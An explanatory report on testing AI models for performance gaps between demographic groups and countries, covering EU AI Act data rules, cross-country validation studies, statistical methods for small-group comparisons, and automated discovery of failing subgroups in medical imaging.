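Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit and law enforcement, to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must also take account of what is particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider that built a hiring model on German applications and sold it in Portugal would have to consider how Portuguese applications differ. Providers must also look for harmful biases in the data and take steps to correct them.

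The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

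Permission to use sensitive data has come earlier than the duties. European data protection law gives special protection to information on racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to age or sex. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, added in the same reform, providers of high-risk systems may use the specially protected kinds to detect and correct bias on six conditions:

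- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- The provider limits reuse and protects people's identities, for example with pseudonyms.
- Only authorised staff have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

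Organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI, may do the same where a bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. It also explains that the permission takes effect before the high-risk duties so that providers can prepare.

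Two of the conditions could cause difficulties later. The ban on sharing may stop a provider from giving the group data to an outside tester. Once the provider has deleted the data, anyone who wants to find out which past decisions the bias affected will have to identify the group's members again.

### Where the cases and their labels come from

Barocas and colleagues compare four sources of test cases:

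| Source | Cost | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Lowest | Testers can start at once | Small groups are often scarce and group labels missing |
| Material from the web | Varies | Testers can pick sources that balance the groups | The people in it have rarely consented |
| Records from actual use | Varies | The cases match the real population and conditions | Small groups stay small and labels may be missing |
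| New data from volunteers | Highest | Testers can balance groups, vary conditions and ask people about themselves | It takes time and burdens groups that are already disadvantaged |

The parliamentarians' portraits came from the web and were well balanced by sex and skin tone, but they were posed and well lit. A shop that counts customers with a camera high on the wall could learn little from testing its system on them.

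Conditions such as lighting, pose and camera quality may also differ between groups. Testers can keep a condition the same for everyone, for instance by using only well-lit photographs. This makes the groups easier to compare but can hide a real problem, because poor light makes software miss dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones. Testing every group under every condition avoids this but requires more tests.

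Each test case also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, but the recorded answer may be wrong, as with the oximeter readings. Testers also have to decide who should assign group labels. People can describe their own race and gender, though official records sometimes contradict them. A trained rater can label skin tone or whether someone wears glasses without guessing anyone's identity, but results by skin tone don't directly measure differences by race.

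### Leaving out one country at a time

A developer often wants to know how a model will do in a country that has supplied no data. Leave-one-country-out testing estimates this from countries that have:

1. Set aside all the records from one country.
2. Train the model on the combined records of the others. Any other step that learns from data, such as filling in missing values, must use only these records too, or information about the excluded country will leak into the model.
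3. Run the finished model on the excluded country and calculate the metrics.
4. Put that country back, set aside the next one and train again from scratch, until each country has had a turn.
5. Compare each country's result with that of a model trained on its own records. The difference estimates what users there lose by relying on foreign data.

Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, did this for childhood anaemia, a lack of haemoglobin in the blood. They used household surveys from Armenia, Bolivia, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Gambia, Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti, Jordan, Kyrgyzstan, Liberia, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. The data covered 68,856 children under five whose haemoglobin the survey teams measured. The models predicted which children were anaemic from information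 such as age, height, recent illness, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude.

The team compared four models. Logistic regression calculates a risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. XGBoost and LightGBM each combine many decision trees. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained on artificial tables of data. It takes labelled examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training.

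This table gives the AUC of two of the models in eight of the countries:

| Country | Logistic regression: own data | Logistic regression: other 15 countries | TabPFN: own data | TabPFN: other 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Armenia | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Gambia | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Ghana | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Jordan | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
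| Bolivia | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Liberia | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Averaged over all 16 countries, moving from local to foreign data lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.63 for logistic regression and from 0.69 to 0.63 for TabPFN. None of the models performed very well even on local data. The surveys contain no direct measure of malaria or inherited blood disorders, which cause much of the anaemia in countries such as Liberia and Sierra Leone.

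Brima and colleagues conclude that the country mattered more than the choice of model, and write that the models' margins of error overlapped in every excluded country. Their detailed results contradict the claim about overlap. In Ghana, the margin of error was 0.65 to 0.69 for logistic regression and 0.58 to 0.61 for TabPFN. In Bolivia, logistic regression did no better than chance, while the other three models reached 0.64 to 0.66. The paper doesn't explain this. Altitude is one possible reason, since much of Bolivia is very high and logistic regression extends the trend it found at lower altitudes.

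TabPFN beat logistic regression in 14 of the 16 countries when trained on local data, often narrowly, but logistic regression won in 11 when only foreign data was used for training. A team that chose its model by testing in its own country could easily have picked the worse one for use in other countries.

The researchers also trained models on one country at a time and tested each on the other 15, which gave 240 pairs of training and test countries. Most AUCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72. Models from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia transferred fairly well, while models from Armenia and Jordan transferred badly, with some AUCs as low as 0.40. Transfer didn't always work in both directions. Models from other countries often did poorly in Ghana, for example.

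To find out how many local records a country needs, the team also trained each model on a small sample from one country and tested it on that country's remaining children. With fewer than about 200 records, TabPFN was clearly the best, and in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 above logistic regression's when data were scarcest. The advantage shrank as the number of records grew. This "few-shot" test used no foreign data, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on 15 other countries and then adapted with 200 local records would do better still.

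Within countries, the team compared the models' AUCs by children's age, sex, household wealth, mother's education, and urban or rural home. AUCs were broadly similar across these groups, and no model consistently did worse for any of them. The largest differences were between the youngest and older children in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana, Gabon and Gambia, but the youngest group had fewer than 100 children in each of those countries. For these groups, the team did not compare calibration or the share of anaemic children a model would miss.

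The group comparison includes no children from Armenia, Bolivia or Jordan. The paper attributes this to small samples, but Jordan had 4,209 children in the main analysis, twice as many as Liberia, which was included. Missing data is a more likely reason. Every record from those three countries lacked at least one input, and in the other 13 countries the number of children in the group comparison almost equals the number of complete records.

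The study probably understates the difficulty of moving a model to a new country, because all 16 surveys used the same standard questionnaire and clinics' own records would differ more between countries. The researchers also checked calibration only for models trained on local data, not for models moved to another country. On the other hand, the surveys date from 2008 to 2024, so part of the apparent difference between countries may be change over time.

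### Testing the whole service

A good result on survey records doesn't guarantee that a screening programme will work. In the Thai eye clinics, for example, dim rooms and slow connections caused problems. Pant, Shah and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (2026) that testers should evaluate everything between the user and the outcome. For an image-based screening tool, that includes the instructions for taking the picture, the image quality check, the model, the threshold and the referral.

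They recommend reporting three kinds of result separately: how well each component works (such as the model's AUC), how often the whole task succeeds (such as how many patients get the right referral), and how much performance drops under difficult conditions (such as background noise, a cheaper phone or a weak connection). A one-page card for buyers would also give the worst result for any group or site and describe what happens when the system can't produce an answer.

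Staff at Wadhwani AI, which has deployed health tools in India, wrote the paper. Their models for detecting chronic lung disease from coughs and speech had stable scores in controlled tests but were less reliable in the field, where microphones, noise and operators varied. The paper gives no figures for this drop in reliability, so it supports testing on site but doesn't show how much such tests would reveal.

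Testing on site has drawbacks too. It is expensive, outsiders may not get permission to do it, and it can be hard to tell which component caused a failure. A laboratory test can isolate the model, so testers have reason to use both methods.

### Who has the means to test

Developers know how their system works and can test its parts separately, even before release. But they often keep the results private, and the public has reason to doubt a company's verdict on its own product. Outsiders are more credible and may notice problems the developer overlooked, but they can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. Careful test design can compensate for this limited access. For example, Stanford researchers comparing speech recognition for Black and white Americans used recordings of both groups saying the same words. Any difference in errors then had to come from how the software processed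 sound, not from its model of which words follow which.

Outside testers face further obstacles in developing economies. Many of the 20 practitioners Dias interviewed in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia named a shortage of computing power as a major problem. One large academic evaluation of 30 language models required $38,001 in access fees for closed models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models, and renting the most powerful processors from Google costs about $64,000 a month.

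Public money is also scarce. India initially allocated about $2 million to AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, while the safety institutes of the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada each had between $36.5 million and $82 million in 2025. Training is expensive, and many skilled people leave for better-paid work abroad.

Computing power matters less for predictive models. In the anaemia study, logistic regression took under a minute and the tree-based models took 5 to 20 minutes, on a single high-end processor. For models like these, obtaining local records with reliable outcomes and group labels is harder. Data protection law can make it harder still. A research centre in Kenya resorted to a complex system that leaves the data on local devices, because national rules limited what it could collect in one place.

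Demand for testing is weak as well. Most developing countries have no law that requires it, and few have many AI developers. One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies that test are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do it to comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. If so, the delay to that law's main duties may also postpone testing outside Europe.

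## Measuring gaps and telling them from chance

A model's error rate on a test set is an estimate of its error rate on everyone it will be used on. Another set of cases from the same population would give a slightly different result, and the difference is likely to be bigger for smaller groups, so small groups often show gaps that are due to chance, while real gaps in them go undetected.

### The margin of error

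Suppose a model gets 20 of 200 cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. The standard error measures how much such a result typically varies from one sample to the next:

standard error = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of cases) = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. Here that is about four points, so the interval runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 800 cases would reduce it to about two points and 3,200 to about one.

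The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model makes no mistakes in 20 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model were certain to be perfect. A common replacement, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0% to 16% for the error rate. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents free software for medical imaging that uses Wilson intervals for error rates and accuracy. For AUC, the software switches to a different formula in groups of 50 cases or fewer, where the usual one is unreliable. It can also use the bootstrap, which works for any metric. It repeatedly draws a random sample from the test cases, putting each case back before drawing the next, and recalculates the metric for each sample. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure was.

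The relevant sample size depends on the metric. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the false negative rate is calculated only from people who have the condition. If 20 of a group's 200 patients are sick and the model misses four of them, its false negative rate is 20%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8% to 42%.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's own result, because both contribute sampling error. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 15%, each measured on 400 cases, their 95% confidence intervals overlap (7.1% to 12.9% and 11.5% to 18.5%). But the interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 9.6 points and excludes zero. Checking whether two intervals overlap can therefore miss a gap that a direct comparison would detect.

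Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. That probability is the p-value. A test's power is the probability that it will find a real gap of a given size to be significant, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two error rates, p₁ and p₂, this requires approximately:

cases per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

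The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% power.

| True error rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 25% | about 100 |

With only 200 cases per group, a statistical test would detect the gap between rates of 10% and 15% about a third of the time. If these were false negative rates, the 680 cases needed in each group would all have to be sick people. Where one person in ten is sick, that means testing about 6,800 people from each group.

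*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are so small that no result could be significant. For example, when a model rejects half of all applicants, even the rejection of all four members of a group would happen by chance 6% of the time. For a group of five, the figure would be 3%.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment with an artificial gap of 0.15. The test certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the affected group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. If a group is too small to certify, the paper recommends treating it as unresolved and reporting its raw result, confidence interval, size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If there are other reasons to suspect harm, testers can examine how the decision procedure works and which inputs it uses, since this evidence doesn't depend on the group's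 size.

### Testing many groups at once

Even if a model treats every group equally, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a gap is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

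The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 × 2 ÷ 20, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and all those before it.

Here is how the three methods would treat 20 groups, five of which have p-values below 0.05:

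| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| **Groups flagged** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search, when testers will follow up every flag and can tolerate a few false ones. A stricter method makes more sense if a hospital would withdraw a model over a single flag.

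Corrections make real gaps harder to find. Under Bonferroni with 20 tests, detecting a gap between 10% and 15% takes about 1,300 cases per group, nearly twice as many as without the correction, so testers have reason to make fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests. Sutariya and Petersen's software makes only one comparison per group and applies the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares each group with people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it, so it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out young men and older women, so the result doesn't show how young women fare relative to everyone else.

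These corrections don't work if the tester chooses the groups after looking at the results. A tester who scans 200 groups and picks the 20 that look worst has made 200 comparisons, so correcting for 20 is not enough.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

If 20 groups of 200 people all have a true error rate of 10%, the worst measured rate will average about 14% and the best about 6%. Comparing only those two groups would suggest a gap of eight points where none exists. Chance also tends to exaggerate real gaps, because it has probably made the worst group's result look worse than its true rate. Testing that group again on new cases removes this exaggeration.

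Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common summaries of differences between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean, exaggerate those differences. The exaggeration grows as testers divide the same people into more groups. A model could therefore seem to vary more by language than by age simply because the test covered 40 languages and 15 age bands.

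They recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its exaggeration is easy to calculate:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose the error rates of 20 groups have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. The observed variance is 9, of which about 4.5 is sampling error. The remaining 4.5 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 2.1 points across groups.

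Bootstrapping needs a further correction because resampling adds random variation of its own. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups, each with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals from 1,000 simulations included zero. The correction above did not help on its own. When they also corrected for the variation from resampling, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

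They then tested a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary intervals indicated that its rate of correctly identifying high earners differed by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the apparent differences could have been due to chance. A developer who relied on the ordinary intervals might have made the model less accurate to fix a gap that may not exist.

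### Borrowing strength from similar groups

With only 25 cases from a group, a tester could report the group's own noisy result or assume that the group is the same as everyone else. Partial pooling combines the two. It assumes that the groups' true error rates vary around an overall mean with a standard deviation of τ (tau), and that each group's observed result differs from its true rate by sampling error, with a standard error of σ (sigma). The estimate for a group is then:

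estimate = overall mean + (τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)) × (group's own result − overall mean)

For example, suppose the overall mean is 10%, τ is 3 points, and three groups each have an observed error rate of 24%. The standard errors below use the overall error rate, which is more stable than each small group's own rate.

| Cases in group | σ | Weight on group's own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 points | 0.2 | 12.8% |
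| 100 | 3 points | 0.5 | 17.0% |
| 900 | 1 point | 0.9 | 22.6% |

The small group's estimate moves most of the way to the mean because six errors in 25 cases could easily be bad luck. On average, these estimates are closer to the truth than the raw results, and the improvement is largest for small groups.

But pooling can hide a real failure. Suppose the model truly gets 24% of cases wrong in the group of 25. The pooled estimate would average 12.8%, so a hospital that investigates any group above 15% would usually not investigate it. The raw result would typically be off by about 8.5 points and the pooled estimate by about 11.

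*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) reports that pooling is most likely to hurt when a group is far from the mean or already has a precise result of its own. In this example, pooling makes the estimate worse on average for a group of 25 whose true error rate is above about 20%, the kind of group a tester most needs to find.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated school test results for groups of students within states. Heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups they were pooled with. One standard pooling method also gave intervals that were too narrow. This can be avoided, since the 95% intervals from several pooling methods in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Even so, a pooled estimate should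 appear next to the group's raw result and number of cases, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from other groups.

### Groups that combine several characteristics

Pooling works better if each group's estimate draws mainly on data from similar groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, do this for groups defined by race, age and sex together. They tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Their full data covered 73,988 admissions to American hospitals, which let them calculate the model's true performance for each group. They then tried to estimate that performance from samples of 5,000. In one sample, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

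Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from its characteristics:

group's error rate = baseline + race effect + age effect + sex effect + effect of this exact combination + effects of clinical factors

The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on the results of other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It also uses clinical factors, such as the average number of hospital visits in the previous year. A penalty pushes each effect towards zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the method reproduces the raw results, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same figure. The researchers chose the penalty by testing how well different values predicted results in data they had held back.

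The estimates were much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But simple partial pooling was about as accurate. Structured regression's main advantages are that it can include clinical factors and has an established way to calculate intervals.

It can also show whether a combination of characteristics has an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. If a model's error rate is 4 percentage points higher for women and 6 points higher for Black patients, one would expect it to be about 10 points higher for Black women. A much larger gap would suggest a problem specific to that combination, and developers might need more data from Black women.

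Herlihy and colleagues looked for such a problem in the recordings from the Stanford comparison of speech recognition for Black and white Americans. There were 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When the team treated every recording as independent, the results suggested that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the separate effects were enough to explain the differences. Forty recordings of one person provide much less information about a group than recordings of 40 people, so a test that treats them all as independent understates the uncertainty. The same applies to repeated scans of one patient.

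### Predicting performance in a new country

Someone who wants to use a model in a new country needs to know how much its performance varies between countries. A random-effects model estimates this, using the same assumptions as partial pooling:

observed AUC in a country = true AUC in that country + sampling error

true AUC in a country = overall mean + that country's difference from the mean

A model tested in ten countries might have a mean AUC of 0.80. Suppose each country's AUC has a standard error of 0.01, and the true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04 between countries. The standard error of the mean is then √((0.04² + 0.01²) ÷ 10) = 0.013, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.83 for the mean.

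That interval describes the average over countries. A prediction interval gives the likely range for one new country, so it has to include the variation between countries:

prediction interval = mean ± 2.31 × √(between-country variance + squared standard error of the mean)

= 0.80 ± 2.31 × √(0.04² + 0.013²) = 0.80 ± 0.097

The prediction interval is roughly 0.70 to 0.90, more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. The multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because ten countries give only a rough estimate of the variation between them. With 100 countries, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.79 to 0.81, but the prediction interval would still be 0.72 to 0.88 because testing more countries doesn't reduce the differences between them.

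Readers often confuse the two. In *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011) examined 44 medical reviews that used random-effects models. None correctly interpreted the main result as an average of effects that differed between studies. They note that a prediction interval requires at least three studies and may be very wide with so few.

A prediction interval calculated this way can extend above 1, the highest possible AUC. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, the plan for a large study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, avoids this by converting each AUC to log(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) before pooling. Converting the result back keeps it below 1. In the ten-country example, the interval would become about 0.69 to 0.88.

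de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, used this method on data from 18 countries. Their eight models included the COVID-19 model described earlier and the British 4C Mortality Score, which predicts whether a patient admitted to hospital with the disease will die there. The results for the 4C score were:

| Metric | Average | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new setting |
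|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Actual deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.71 | 0.45 to 1.11 | 0.21 to 2.39 |

As with the earlier model, calibration was much less stable than AUC. Actual deaths in a new setting might be a fifth of the predicted number or more than double it. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (Barreñada, 2025) extends the method to the whole calibration curve. The whole curve matters because a model can predict the right total number of deaths while overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones.

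A prediction interval applies only to new settings that resemble those already tested, and testing in one country is not enough to calculate one. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* describes a Dutch model that predicts how long children's kidney transplants will last. Its AUC for ten-year survival was 0.77 on Dutch patients held back from training, which gave no indication of how far it would fall in Germany (0.63) and France (0.60).

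*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* pools external tests of seven models and reports that they caught 68% of cases on average, with a prediction interval of 25% to 94%. The interval reflects differences between the models as well as between the populations, so it doesn't show how far any one model's performance would vary between countries.

Comparisons between countries or languages can also mislead if the tests differ. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) analysed 1,364 published results from 13 language models and variants on 11 sets of tasks. Haitian Creole ranked among the top ten languages by average score, but it appeared in only one set, which was easy for the models. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of separate effects for the language, the task and the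 language model, plus random error. Haitian Creole fell to 34th once they removed the task effect. The method assumes that a language raises or lowers scores by the same amount on every task, which may not be true. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers removed outliers.

### When metrics disagree

Even with plenty of data, the group that is worse off can depend on the metric. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people from each of two groups:

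| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 400 |
| Sick people it misses | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy people it flags | 180 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 10% | **25%** |
| False positive rate | **20%** | 10% |
| Accuracy | **81%** | 84% |
| Share of flags correct | **33%** | 83% |

The worse result for each metric is in bold. Group A does worse on three of the four. But if a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm only means a second test, group B is in more danger, and counting how many metrics favour each group would give the wrong answer.

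In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this kind of disagreement in face recognition and proposed an index on which 0 means that the metrics agree perfectly. Alsayed reports values of about 1.1 for one system and 1.0 for another, and concludes that disagreement is substantial and that developers should not rely on a single metric.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the study is poor evidence for it. Its four groups are people whose names start with A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z, so it doesn't measure differences by race, age or sex. In its detailed figures, the groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and false negatives, from A–F (best) to S–Z (worst). The index is high because the formula compares accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either scale. The index is about 0.9 on the printed figures,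 but reversing accuracy brings it down to about 0.02, which is almost perfect agreement. Some of the printed figures are also impossible. A group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but the study lists 90%.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to read chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images chosen to represent five racial groups. The rate at which the model wrongly labeled sick patients "no finding" differed significantly between the groups, but its AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the single threshold used for all of them fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

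Their other example is a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups but its AUC did not, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups.

Neither example proves that the AUCs were equal, since a test may have enough data to detect a gap on one metric but not on another. In the diabetes study, Herlihy and colleagues found significant differences between groups in false positive rates but not in false negative rates. They considered the false negative result inconclusive because the intervals were so wide.

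Testers can reduce the confusion by deciding in advance which error does the most harm and making its rate the main metric. Without that choice, someone who checks five metrics in each of 20 groups can probably find one comparison among the 100 that supports whatever conclusion they prefer.

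## Finding failing groups that nobody listed in advance

A test that compares a fixed list of groups misses a failure if the people affected share a trait nobody recorded, or a combination of traits nobody thought to check. Several methods search for such groups automatically, but people still have to work out what the members of each group have in common and whether the model really fails on them.

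### Subtypes within one label

A label such as "collapsed lung" covers cases that look different and carry different risks, and a model can fail on one kind without failing on the others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

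About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for these cases and 0.77 for those without a drain, so it was worse at finding patients whose untreated condition could kill them than patients whom doctors were already treating.

A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 had a similar but smaller weakness. It caught 98% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the subtle ones.

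Experts can list subtypes in advance and label every test case, but they will find only the subtypes they think of. Reviewing the model's errors can reveal subtypes nobody expected, though a reviewer may overlook a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, which partly separated collapsed-lung cases with chest drains from those without. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the cluster with many errors and 84% in the cluster with few. On limb X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subtypes, although the model's AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing worn joints.

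### Combinations of characteristics

A model can also treat two sexes and two races equally while treating their combinations very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example, in which a model approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
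|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Testers could check four combinations by hand, but 18 yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 full combinations, and about 387 million groups if a group's definition can leave some characteristics out. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a collection of groups like this for unequal treatment is equivalent to a standard machine-learning problem. No efficient method is likely to solve that problem in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on it in practice.

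They also point out that no test can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the people a model got wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. A useful search therefore has to cover only groups that a fairly simple rule could identify without knowing where the errors were.

### How slice discovery works

Photographs and sound recordings don't come with a list of characteristics to combine. Slice discovery searches them for failing groups in four steps:

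1. **Represent each case as a vector.** A neural network converts each image or recording to a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. **Cluster the cases.** An algorithm groups cases that have similar vectors and on which the model made similar predictions or errors.
3. **Describe the clusters with many errors.** A person looks for what the cases share, or software suggests a phrase.
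4. **Confirm the description on fresh data.** Testers collect new cases that fit the description and measure the model's performance on them.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that names a cluster by finding the nearest phrase, using a network that gives images and phrases comparable vectors. The researchers tested it 1,235 times on photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings in which they already knew of a failing group. It found 36% of these groups, which was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods but still low enough that a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model works for everyone.

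The results also depend on which vectors developers use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that clustering the tested model's internal vectors can miss failures caused by how an image was taken, because training makes a network discard details that don't help with its task. The number of clusters matters too, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

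### A clinical test on 223,228 chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts. They had 223,228 X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained the model on 80% of the images, used 10% to find 15 clusters, and measured performance on the remaining 22,281.

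Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across the discovered groups, according to the study's summary, though its detailed results go up to 0.92. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information, such as age, race, other illnesses and the direction of the X-ray.

The team compared each discovered group with all the other images, correcting for the number of comparisons, and found significant differences in accuracy for 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded groups. They then looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common or rare in each discovered group. The strongest links were with the view and direction of the X-ray, while race and sex had weaker links. Some groups also contained many patients with tubes or other medical devices.

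They also tested the search on failures they created. They added a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, each to 80% of the images with enlarged hearts and 20% of those without, and trained a new model on the images. The search separated all four combinations of the two marks without any information about either mark. This shows that the method can find strong effects, but doesn't show whether it can find subtle ones.

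When the team used vectors from a network trained on biomedical images instead of general images, the gaps were about as large but some of the groups changed. For example, the new search found a group of older patients but none linked to body mass index (BMI).

These are the results for all the test images and some of the discovered groups:

| Group | Main characteristics | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
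|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 87% | 53% | 6% |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 2% | 98% |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers | 76% | 23% | 24% |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, medical devices | 77% | 41% | 17% |
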